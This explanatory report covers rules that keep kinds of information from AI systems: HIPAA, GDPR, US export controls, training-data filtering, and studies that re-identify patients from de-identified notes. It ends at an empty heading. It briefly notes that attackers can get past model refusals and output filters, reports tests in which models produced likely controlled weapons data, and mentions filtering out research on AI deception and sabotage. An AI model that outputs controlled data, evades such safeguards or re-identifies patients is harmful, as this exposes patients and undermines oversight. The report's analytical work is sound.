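# Keeping categories of information from AI systems

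## What does it mean to forbid a category of information to an AI system?

A category-based input restriction ("input restriction" for short) is a rule that forbids named kinds of information, such as patient records or weapons designs, from reaching an AI system, whatever the purpose. Health law, export control and the rules on state secrets all contain restrictions that work roughly this way, most of them older than the chatbots they now cover. Some AI developers apply the same idea to their models' training text. Stating an input restriction is easier than determining how far it limits the information the system ends up with, because a language model can infer some facts that nobody gave it.

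Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's chart into a chatbot and asks for a summary. In the United States, this falls under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The chart may leave the clinic's systems for the AI company's servers, and the law firm Holland & Hart explains that this counts as a disclosure of protected health information. The clinic therefore needs a contract with the AI company, called a business associate agreement, before the nurse pastes anything. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) forbids customers without that contract from using the company's services with protected health information. Even in a research study that a review board had approved, a file of patient information went to an outside AI platform by mistake on 25 May 2026. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a Californian hospital system, told patients that the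 file may have held record numbers, birth dates and some orthopaedic details.

An engineer who uploads a drawing of a missile part is subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military goods and know-how. The rules control "technical data", which the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines to include blueprints and drawings needed to design, build or repair a weapon. The upload is not always a breach. Under the eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, a person in the United States may send technical data to a US person in the United States without exporting anything. But releasing the same drawing to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export, according to the regulations as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. Whether the upload breaks the rules therefore depends heavily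 on who runs the servers and who can read what is on them.

A developer that removes a topic from its training data is usually following its own policy, not a law. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic scored every document in a training collection for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a chosen threshold and trained new models from scratch on the rest.

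### Inputs, outputs, uses and users

In all of these cases, somebody identifies what kind of information it is and blocks it before it reaches the AI system. The clearest example is a March 2026 notice from the US Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which supervises how federal agencies handle classified records. The notice prohibits agency staff from entering classified information, or sensitive material that falls short of classification ("controlled unclassified information"), into any AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to an environment without the right accreditation. This applies even if an employee only wants a spelling check. The health and export rules are looser, since a contract or the recipient's nationality can make sharing permissible, but they also begin by sorting information into kinds.

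Rules can also restrict what a model outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that US export law already applies to what a model writes. It reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an ITAR expert and put straightforward questions to models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result is a proof of concept. A ban on uploading technical drawings would not have prevented these outputs, because no engineer had to upload one to get them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and check the answers with classifiers, programs that sort text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge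 in AI models* points out that such safeguards leave the knowledge stored in the model unchanged.

A rule on uses would depend on what somebody means to do with the information. In *Data Is What Data Does*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2024) argues that privacy law should move in this direction and focus on harm and risk, because nobody can tell from the data alone what needs protecting. Under such a rule, a clinic might give the nurse's chart to a system that drafts discharge letters but refuse it to one that sets insurance prices, whereas an input restriction would treat both systems alike.

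Other rules concern who may use a model. In June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). The order restricted access to the models but did not change what they had learned. By 1 July the government was preparing to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

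### Where information enters

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training, the developer adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. What the model learns from the documents is spread across the weights rather than stored as files, although models also memorise some passages almost word for word. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge and notes how hard it is to correct without costly retraining.

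Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can find a particular record in a model's weights and delete it, as one would in a database. The dependable method is to remove the record from the training data and train a new model, which is often prohibitively expensive. A restriction on pretraining therefore has to be applied through data filtering, which removes documents or passages of a given kind before training starts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers already do some basic filtering for safety.

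Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training on chosen data, and it also changes the weights. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records puts traces of those records into the model, where they stay until it discards that version. The people who fine-tune a model are often not the people who pretrained it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control fine-tuning, and anyone who downloads them can train the model on the text that the developer left out.

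The context is the text a model can read while it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's message, and any documents that came with it. The nurse's chart and the engineer's drawing are both part of the context. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes how the model computes temporary internal states for this text as it reads and, in the usual design, keeps them in a cache and uses them to produce each new word. The weights don't change, so once the session ends and the cache is gone, the model is the same as it was before the nurse opened it.

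With retrieval, software searches a document collection or the web when a question comes in and places what it finds in the context. Again nothing reaches the weights, but this can undo a restriction on training data in seconds. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models they had pretrained without certain biology texts could still answer questions on the subject when the context included a passage with the answer. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also make use of this. It could leave hazardous material out of the weights and store it in a separate database connected only for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

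Stored memory outlasts the session without changing the weights. Some assistants keep notes about a user and put them back into the context next time. Companies also keep logs. In a warning carried on the website Privacy-Web, the Dutch data protection authority says that most companies behind chatbots store everything users enter. In one breach reported to the authority, a general practice employee had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot. Systems differ in how they use what they store. ISOO distinguishes "open" systems, which may go on learning from what users type, from "closed" systems, which stay fixed until a developer changes them, and one-way systems, which draw in outside information but do not pass on what the user provides. In an open system, the chart can pass from the context into a log, and from there into the weights of a later version.

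Researchers are also making the distinction between context and weights less clear. A model can use text in its context immediately but doesn't retain it afterward. Lasting changes require fine-tuning, which needs a slow training run for each new body of text. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) presents a method for converting a long context directly into a small set of additional weights. If such methods become common, a company's promise to show its model a document but never train on it will need more careful wording.

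### Trained, shown or inferred

A model can know a fact because developers trained it on the fact, because someone put the fact in its context, or because it inferred the fact from other facts. Retrieval and stored memory are ways of putting facts in the context. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's knowledge as everything available to it, whether in its weights, in its context or through search. The paper calls given facts axioms and the facts that follow from them theorems.

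Their example is a toy zoology in which anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If the developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly, the model still has every concept that makes up "tiger", because it uses them to understand cats and zebras. Somebody can define the missing animal in a sentence, under any name, and the model will reason about it as before. Removing "striped" and "big" as well would prevent this, but it would also make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

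The example is deliberately simple, and a person supplies the definition. Bogen and colleagues give one closer to the nurse's case. A developer retrains a model without one patient's records but with those of many similar people. A user then enters the patient's address and demographic details, which may all be public. The model combines these with patterns it has learned and makes a correct statement about the patient's health, although the patient's records were in neither its training data nor its context.

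An input restriction directly controls only what a model is trained on and what it is shown. It can also make the forbidden information harder to infer by removing premises, though how much harder depends on what remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions early language models that picked up knowledge seemingly absent from their training data, but also that unwanted fragments often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. A model that appears to have inferred something may therefore have read it in a passage left in the data. Telling the two apart requires knowing exactly what the model read.

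### Protecting the information, or limiting the model

People write input restrictions either to keep information from leaking through the model to somebody who should not have it, or to limit the model's own knowledge or abilities.

The legal regimes come from the first concern. They protect a patient, a weapons programme or a state secret, and they treat an AI system as one more place from which information might leak. An agency may put classified records into an AI system with the right accreditation, because the concern is where the records go, not whether the model reads them. By the same logic, harm can occur even if the model learns nothing. The OECD's *RIZAP Employee Uploads Sensitive Customer Data to External AI Service* (2026) describes a case in Japan in which an employee uploaded customers' names, health conditions and insurance numbers to an outside service. The entry still classes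 the event as a privacy breach, although the data was soon gone and nobody trained a model on it.

Chen and colleagues filtered out weapons text to limit the model itself. Anthropic's reasoning is that a determined attacker may get past refusals and output filters, so it would be safer if the model lacked the knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest going further and filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work. Proposals to restrict a model's situational awareness, its knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, also aim to limit the model.

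These purposes require different treatment of public information. The ITAR definition of technical data excludes information in the public domain and principles commonly taught in schools and universities, because there is no secret left to protect. But a developer that wants a model to lack certain knowledge filters public text, because the model trains mostly on it. The purposes also differ in whether it matters how the model came by a fact. A hospital has leaked nothing if a model infers a diagnosis, though the patient may feel that it has, whereas a restriction meant to keep a model from knowing how to make a weapon has failed if the model infers one of the steps.

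Filtering training data can serve to prevent leaks or to limit what a model can do, so the two purposes are easy to confuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal details from all the pretraining data, and removing duplicate passages so that the model would memorise less. Both steps guard against leaks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for its open-weights model. That filtering was meant to limit the model's abilities.

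### Three tests

Some categories of information are easier to recognise than others. A classified document is normally marked as classified, and HIPAA lists eighteen identifiers to strip from a record. Technical data is harder to classify. According to Just Security, an expert typically needs hours to decide whether a document is controlled. Solove thinks many categories of sensitive personal data have boundaries too blurry to be useful. A training filter has to make the same kind of decision automatically for hundreds of millions of documents.

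Compliance is often hard to check. Loma Linda University Health asked the AI platform to delete its file, but a hospital in that position normally has to rely on the platform's assurance that it did. Outsiders know even less about pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman, who worked on that study, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive".

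A third question is whether a model can infer the forbidden information from what it was allowed to learn. A developer could define "tiger" exactly, prove to an auditor that the training data contained nothing about tigers, and still have a model that can reason about them. The developer could widen the category until the forbidden information no longer follows from what remains, but a wider category is harder to recognise and also excludes useful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer that wants an image model to be unable to draw Spiderman. Removing every copyrighted picture of the character is not enough, since the model may reconstruct him from other material. To be safe, the developer would also have to remove comic books, spiders, the human form, and the colours red and blue.

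## How do health privacy rules limit what AI systems receive, and does removing identifiers work?

Whether the US health privacy law HIPAA protects information depends partly on who holds it. HIPAA covers "protected health information", which means information that a covered entity or one of its contractors holds about a person's health, care or medical bills, and that identifies the person or could reasonably do so. The covered entities are health plans, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and the clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats. HIPAA therefore covers a blood test result in a hospital's files but not the same result in the patient's diary.

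A covered entity may use this information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient. Most other uses need the patient's written authorisation. The nurse who wants a chart summarised therefore has a permitted purpose, but the AI company may not be a permitted recipient. An outside company that handles patient information on a clinic's behalf is a "business associate", and the clinic needs a business associate agreement with it. The agreement states what the company may do with the records and requires it to keep them secure, report breaches, and return or destroy the records when the contract ends, if feasible. A company that rents its servers from another firm must impose the same terms on that firm.

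Once an agreement with the vendor is in place, a model can receive the whole record, names included. For *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), Palacios, Neeley and colleagues sent the notes of children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital to language models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Under their agreement, the service did not keep the text or train on it, so the records entered the models' context but not their weights. A vendor would normally need each patient's authorisation to train its own general-purpose model on such records, but an agreement can let it remove the identifiers first and train on what is left.

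If the patient downloads the same chart and uploads it to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA's limits on use and disclosure still apply to the clinic's copy but not to the uploaded one. The patient is not a covered entity, and the chatbot company is not working for one. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against the company if it breaks its privacy promises, and some states, such as Washington, have their own laws on consumer health data.

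In November 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a final rule that will soon give clinics 15 days, down from 30, to answer a patient's request for records and will make transfers to personal health apps free, according to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). Paula Stannard, who heads the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, is "convinced" that the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination, Hughes reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (2026). The rule will probably also move more records to companies that HIPAA does not cover.

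HIPAA also has a Security Rule, which governs how covered entities and business associates protect electronic records. In January 2025, HHS proposed a rewrite that would require these organisations to include AI tools in their risk assessments but would not ban training on patient records. HHS explained in the proposal that HIPAA covers patient information in AI training data and prediction models when one of these organisations holds it for its regulated work. The final rule is no longer on the department's current agenda. The EHR Association, which represents makers of health-record software, puts the delay at July 2027 or later in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), and wants HHS to consider issuing a new proposal instead. The older Security Rule remains in force. It protects patient information in a training set as it does anywhere else, but has no provisions written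 for AI.

### Two ways out of the category

HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification. Information de-identified by either method is no longer protected health information, so a hospital can sell it, publish it or train a model on it without a business associate agreement or the patients' permission. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multibillion-dollar market in such data.

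Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier relating to patients and to their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. For dates relating to the patient, the hospital can keep only the year. It must remove every place smaller than a state, but can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last kind covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could use what remains, alone or combined with other information, to identify a patient. HHS reads this condition narrowly in its guidance, so merely knowing of research on re-identification does not count as actual knowledge.

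The alternative is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical training examines the data and concludes that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert must consider who is likely to receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain, and document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

A program can do most of what Safe Harbor requires by searching a note for the listed identifiers. Expert determination requires an expert to consider what a recipient could infer. Hospitals mostly use software to remove identifiers from large collections of notes, and the re-identification experiments test either that software or the Safe Harbor list behind it.

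### The European prohibition

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain kinds of personal data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The ban covers data about health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and trade union membership, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, scientific research under certain conditions, and data that the person has plainly made public. "Processing" includes collecting, storing and using data, so the ban applies both to training a model on a health record and to putting the record in the model's context.

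The GDPR binds almost any organisation that handles personal data, whereas HIPAA binds only part of the health sector. If a patient in France uploads a chart to a consumer chatbot, the company that runs it still needs the patient's explicit consent or another exception under Article 9. The EU's highest court has also applied Article 9 to sensitive facts that someone could infer from ordinary data. Unlike HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, the GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove. It treats data as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person, a test closer to HIPAA's expert determination.

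This ban is hard to follow for developers who train models on text from the web. A forum post about a neighbour's cancer contains health data that the neighbour did not publish, and no developer can ask for consent from everyone mentioned in billions of pages. In November 2025 the European Commission therefore proposed a new exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. A developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data and remove any that it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could leave the data in the training set but would have to prevent the model from revealing it, so the rule would restrict the model's outputs instead of its inputs.

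The exception is not law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a negotiating position. It includes new safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data in AI training, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which is expected in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). In early October the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Until the two institutions agree, Article 9 applies with its existing exceptions.

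A broader clause in the same package would let companies treat AI development as a "legitimate interest", a legal basis for using personal data without consent. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". noyb points out that the safeguards the Council added to this clause, such as a right to object in some cases, already apply under the GDPR. The Commission had also wanted to say that data is not necessarily personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. White reports that the Council kept the existing definition after Europe's data protection authorities warned against changing it. That change would have made it easier for a developer to argue that hospital notes without names were outside the GDPR.

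A separate law, the AI Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and contains a much narrower permission. It lets companies process special-category data to find and correct bias in AI systems only where this is "strictly necessary" (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

### Finding patients in masked notes

Jiang and colleagues write that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's work on re-identification directly shaped Safe Harbor's list of identifiers. Sweeney matched supposedly anonymous medical data with public records and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. She also calculated that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of sex, birth date and ZIP code. Her data came in tables, where each column held one kind of fact, so the hospital could delete the risky columns. Doctors' notes are harder to de-identify because they are free text,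 and clues to a patient's identity can appear in any sentence.

In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) used three de-identification tools to mask notes on heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, and tested whether the notes could still be matched to the patients. They trained two neural networks together, one to read notes and the other to read a table of patients' details, such as sex, birth date and address. The networks learned to give a note and its patient similar numerical codes, and the system guessed the patient whose code was closest to the note's. With very little of the text masked, it guessed correctly about 90% of the time. When the best tool had masked over a fifth of the text, including everything it recognised as an identifier, the system still picked the right patient for 9% of notes. Random guessing among the several thousand patients in the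 database would have been right less than 0.1% of the time.

The 9% figure probably overstates the risk for an ordinary note. The team deliberately chose notes rich in identifying details, because accuracy was only 5% when they used the first note in each patient's file. The attack also needs the table of patient details and tens of thousands of other notes masked in the same way. The result does not show that the Safe Harbor list is too short. Morris and colleagues attribute about half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes to combinations of details that would not identify anyone on their own. In one case, the patient was the only person in the database with a particular age, sex and city of origin. But Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove the city, so that match relied on a listed detail that the masking tool had missed.

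Jiang and colleagues, at New York University, argue that patients would remain exposed even if a tool missed nothing. They draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The patient's identity (I), meaning facts such as where the person lives and works, influences three kinds of information: sensitive details on the Safe Harbor list (S), medical facts (M) and other facts, such as hobbies (N). The doctor writes the note (X) from all three. De-identification cuts the arrow from S to X, but the edited note X′ is still connected to the deleted details by two other paths:

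X′ ← M ← I → S

X′ ← N ← I → S

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a note from which a tool has removed the birth date and ZIP code, leaving only that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. The pregnancy shows that the patient is female and roughly how old she is, and the dressage suggests a wealthy neighbourhood. To prevent both inferences, the hospital would have to delete the medical facts and the rest of the patient's story, which would make the note useless to a researcher. Jiang and colleagues conclude that better software cannot solve the problem, because the content that makes a note useful also links it to the patient.

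They tested this on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York. A standard tool, Philter, removed the identifiers. The team then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict six facts from each edited note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note. These facts stand in for Sweeney's sex, birth date and ZIP code. The model had previously been trained only on general text, and the team tested it on patients whose notes were not in its training data. It beat random guessing on all six facts, even with only 1,000 training examples. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, but Safe Harbor does not require removing the patient's sex.

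In the re-identification attack, the attacker predicts the six facts, searches a patient database for everyone who fits, and picks one of those people at random. The chance of success is the probability that the matching group includes the right patient, divided by the size of the group. The attacker can accept several likely values for each fact, which makes the group more likely to include the patient but also makes it larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination, and the best one identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, or roughly 58 people in a test group of about 17,000. An attacker who guessed the most common value for each fact, without reading the notes, succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, or for one or two people. Using the model therefore multiplied the risk by about 37.

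The absolute risk is therefore low. Jiang and colleagues reply that even a small chance matters to a patient with a rare or stigmatised condition, and that a low rate can still identify many people in a large dataset. They estimate about 170 identified patients for a research collection the size of MIMIC-IV, a public set of intensive-care and emergency records, and more than 800,000 for the 278 million Americans who live in cities. The second estimate is not convincing because it assumes the rate stays the same as the database grows. The last step of the attack picks at random among the people who match a description, and a database of 278 million people would contain far more matches than one hospital's list. On the other hand, the study used BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current models, and a real attacker would not choose at random. An AI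 agent could search news reports and social media for the person who fits. The study did not measure how much this would raise the success rate.

In a further experiment, the team deleted everything from the notes except the diagnosis and had the model predict the patient's borough instead of the patient's identity. The scores below are AUCs, which measure how well a model ranks the patients who live in a borough above those who don't. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is a perfect ranking.

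| What the model could read | AUC for predicting the borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.00 |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| De-identified note | 78.35 |
| Original note with identifiers | 82.78 |

Illnesses are not spread evenly across New York, so a diagnosis carries some information about where a patient lives. But 58.57 is only a modest improvement on guessing, and a borough can have more than two million residents. The 4.43-point gap between the last two rows is more striking, because it means that removing the identifiers made the model only slightly worse at locating patients. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. Some of the risk may instead come from identifiers that Philter missed. NYU Langone has three locations, and the name of a clinic or building left in a note could reveal the borough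 without any inference from medical facts or hobbies.

### Identifiers that tools and people miss

Such names often remain after de-identification. Palacios and colleagues asked eight language models to remove everything on the Safe Harbor list from 100 Texas Children's Hospital notes, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed 96.0% of the marked identifiers. Stanford's TiDE, a tool built for this task, removed 75.9%, although the researchers had switched off its usual list of each patient's known details so that all the systems worked from the same text.

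Sonnet missed 211 identifiers in this test, of which 61 depended on local knowledge. Most of these 61 were abbreviations such as "TCH", for the hospital, or the names of buildings, which look like clinical shorthand to an outsider. When the researchers added four kinds of local identifier to the instructions, the number of local identifiers missed fell from 61 to 13. The model could already recognise them, but its original instructions had not specified that they counted as identifiers. Palacios and colleagues argue that they fall under Safe Harbor's catch-all, and that each hospital needs its own instructions because abbreviations and note formats vary between hospitals.

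The annotators had missed some identifiers as well. The language models removed 414 items that no human had marked, and the scoring counted each one as an error. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers. In the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, correcting the human labels raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. These were the worst cases, so the average note has fewer gaps, but the result casts doubt on the scores that vendors and hospitals rely on, because a tool can score 99% against human labels and still leave identifiers that neither it nor the annotators noticed.

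Local identifiers can reveal who a patient is. Palacios and colleagues cite hospital discharge data from Washington State that included the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician but no patient names or addresses. Researchers compared the data with newspaper stories about 81 named patients and matched 35 of them to one record each.

Using an outside AI service to remove identifiers from notes means giving one AI system the full record to keep it from others. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, avoided this by running a language model on a single workstation, so that no text left the site. Combined with older detection methods, the model found 98.9% of the 889 identifiers in a set of nursing notes, missing 10, and 95.3% of the 29,023 in a set of hospital discharge summaries, missing more than 1,300. Burkin could count the identifiers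 because they were realistic fakes. Higher detection rates also usually meant deleting more harmless text. When Burkin had the model check its own findings to reduce this, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers.

### Experts, contracts and limited access

Defenders of the current system can answer that these attacks assume the attacker has more information than a real recipient would. Morris and colleagues needed a table of the patients' details, and Jiang and colleagues gave their attacker the complete patient list and well over 100,000 labelled hospital notes. A research group that receives notes with identifiers removed normally has none of this. Jiang and colleagues respond that voter rolls list names, addresses, birth dates and sex, and that stolen health records are widely available. Both kinds of attacker are plausible, and the risk depends on which kind gets the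 data.

Under expert determination, an expert can approve notes for a university team working on locked-down servers and refuse to approve the same notes for publication on the web. The expert can also measure the risk directly. Morris and colleagues suggest that a hospital attack its own data at several levels of masking and choose the lightest one that keeps re-identification below a set limit. For their heart-failure notes, a 1% limit would have required masking more than 20% of the text, a considerable loss for anyone studying them. Neither team tested notes that an expert had cleared for a particular recipient, so their success rates do not apply to notes released that way.

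Contracts can cover much of what masking leaves exposed. HIPAA allows a "limited data set" to keep dates, towns and ZIP codes. The hospital may share it for research, public health or health care operations if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. Only approved users can access MIMIC-IV, even though the hospital's identifiers have been removed. Burkin notes that data use agreements and institutional policies often bar researchers from sending such notes to hosted language models, so limits on what an AI system receives can still apply after de-identification. Burkin wrote the study's software with an AI coding assistant under a restriction of this kind. The assistant received only counts, error rates and fictional examples, and a later audit of its session logs found no text from the notes.

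Jiang and colleagues propose adding to these controls. Access to riskier data would require stricter vetting and regular outside audits, and hidden marks in the data would let a hospital trace a leaked copy. Patients would be warned that de-identification lowers the risk without removing it. Hospitals would also withhold data whose scientific value does not justify the exposure.

These measures depend on the data staying with people who have agreed to the terms. They also become less effective as technology improves. Morris and colleagues compare de-identification to encryption, whose strength depends on the computers available to break it. An expert who judged the risk "very small" in 2018 could not have tested the notes against a 2026 model. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval for this reason, but a hospital cannot recall notes it has already published. Models can also memorise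 passages from their training data, so Jiang and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned on de-identified notes needs the same protection as the notes.

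## What do export controls allow an AI system to be given?

HIPAA's limits depend largely on who holds a patient's record, while US export controls depend more on who receives the information and which country they are in or come from. The State Department administers one set of rules, ITAR, which covers military items and the technical data about them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the other, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, including "dual-use" goods that have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips and some machine tools. The EAR's counterpart to technical data is "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

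ITAR is stricter than the EAR. Under ITAR, an exporter needs a licence or a specific exemption to send technical data to any foreign country, even an ally. Under the EAR, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use, and much ordinary commercial technology can go to most countries without one. Both regimes generally exclude published information.

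Neither regime forbids giving data to a model as such. A model is not a person, so it cannot be a foreign person. An American arms maker can let a model on its own computers read its unclassified missile drawings, as long as only US persons can see the drawings and what the model writes about them. The company may not send the drawings abroad or release them to a foreign person without authorisation. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not an engineer in the US on a work visa.

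Lawyers call a release to a foreign person inside the United States a "deemed export", because it counts as an export to that person's home country. Under the EAR, as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, that country is the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". ITAR counts every country in which the person has ever held citizenship. A release to a Canadian engineer who used to be an Iranian citizen is therefore an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under ITAR.

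A release happens only when the foreign person receives the information. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and the State Department took the same view of ITAR that year. But if a foreign employee opens the file, whoever gave them access has made an export.

### Uploading a drawing to a commercial assistant

Suppose an engineer in Ohio, a US citizen, uploads an unclassified drawing of a missile fin to a commercial assistant and asks it to check the tolerances. The engineer's browser encrypts the drawing and sends it to the AI company. The company's servers decrypt it, convert it into numbers and run the model on them.

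If the servers are in Ireland, the engineer has exported the drawing even if nobody there looks at it. The engineer may not know where the servers are, since an AI company can send requests to whichever data centre has spare capacity. If the servers are in Virginia, the outcome depends on who sees the drawing. The AI company's technicians may be able to open stored conversations, and reviewers may read the ones that a safety filter flags. The cloud company that owns the servers has technicians too, and the engineer's colleagues may share the same workspace. There is no export if everyone who sees the drawing is a US person in the United States, but if a technician who is an Indian citizen on a work visa opens the file, that is an export to India without a licence.

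The engineer's employer would probably never find out, but it could avoid the problem by using one of the separate cloud services that only US persons administer, or by running a downloaded model on its own computers. The model's answer needs the same protection as the drawing. A summary that gives the fin's dimensions and tolerances is also technical data, and the engineer would export it by forwarding it to a foreign colleague.

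ITAR has an exception for encrypted data, in 22 CFR 120.54, but it does not help much with giving data to an AI system. Sending or storing unclassified technical data abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody deliberately sends it to, or stores it in, Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. "End-to-end" means that the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and that no third party has the means to decrypt it. A company can therefore keep encrypted backups in Ireland if it holds the only keys. The EAR has a very similar exception.

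A commercial assistant has to read the drawing, so the AI company must be able to decrypt it, and encryption in the engineer's browser protects the drawing only until it reaches the company's servers. The engineer could argue that the AI company is the intended recipient rather than a third party, but the recipient must then be a US person in the United States or have authorisation to receive the data. On that reading, the exception would cover a drawing that passes through a foreign cable on its way to Virginia, but not one that a server in Ireland decrypts for the model, because ITAR counts using a key to decrypt technical data abroad as a release.

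If the AI company also trains on the conversation, the drawing can affect the weights of a later model, which people all over the world may use. A model is unlikely to memorise one drawing from a very large collection, though fine-tuning on a small set makes memorisation more likely. By the 2016 reasoning, the drawing has not been released merely because a foreign user could extract it. If the model does reproduce it for a foreign user, an export has probably occurred, but it is unclear whether the engineer's employer, the AI company or both would be responsible. ITAR has no provision written for this case.

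### Training data and weights

A company that fine-tunes a model on controlled drawings must also control the training data. Technical data keeps its legal status in a dataset, so a foreign researcher on the project needs authorisation to read it.

Whether a model's weights count as technical data is harder to settle. If someone can extract a controlled drawing from them, the weights arguably contain technical data in another form, as a compressed file does. But nobody can open the weights and find the drawing, and the model may reproduce it only in part or with errors. ITAR's definition of technical data also includes software directly related to a military item, so a model trained to steer a particular missile would probably fall under ITAR even if all its training documents were public.

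Weights might also count as controlled because of what the model can do. In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry for model weights, number 4E091, to the EAR's list of controlled items. The entry covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and it applied whether or not the training data contained anything secret. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the entry applied to the weights and not to use of the model.

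The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Some commentators date the rescission to the May 2025 announcement or earlier. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the formal rescission removed entry 4E091. The EAR's list therefore no longer has an entry for powerful models' weights as such, although weights could still fall under either regime because of what they contain.

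### The letters of June 2026

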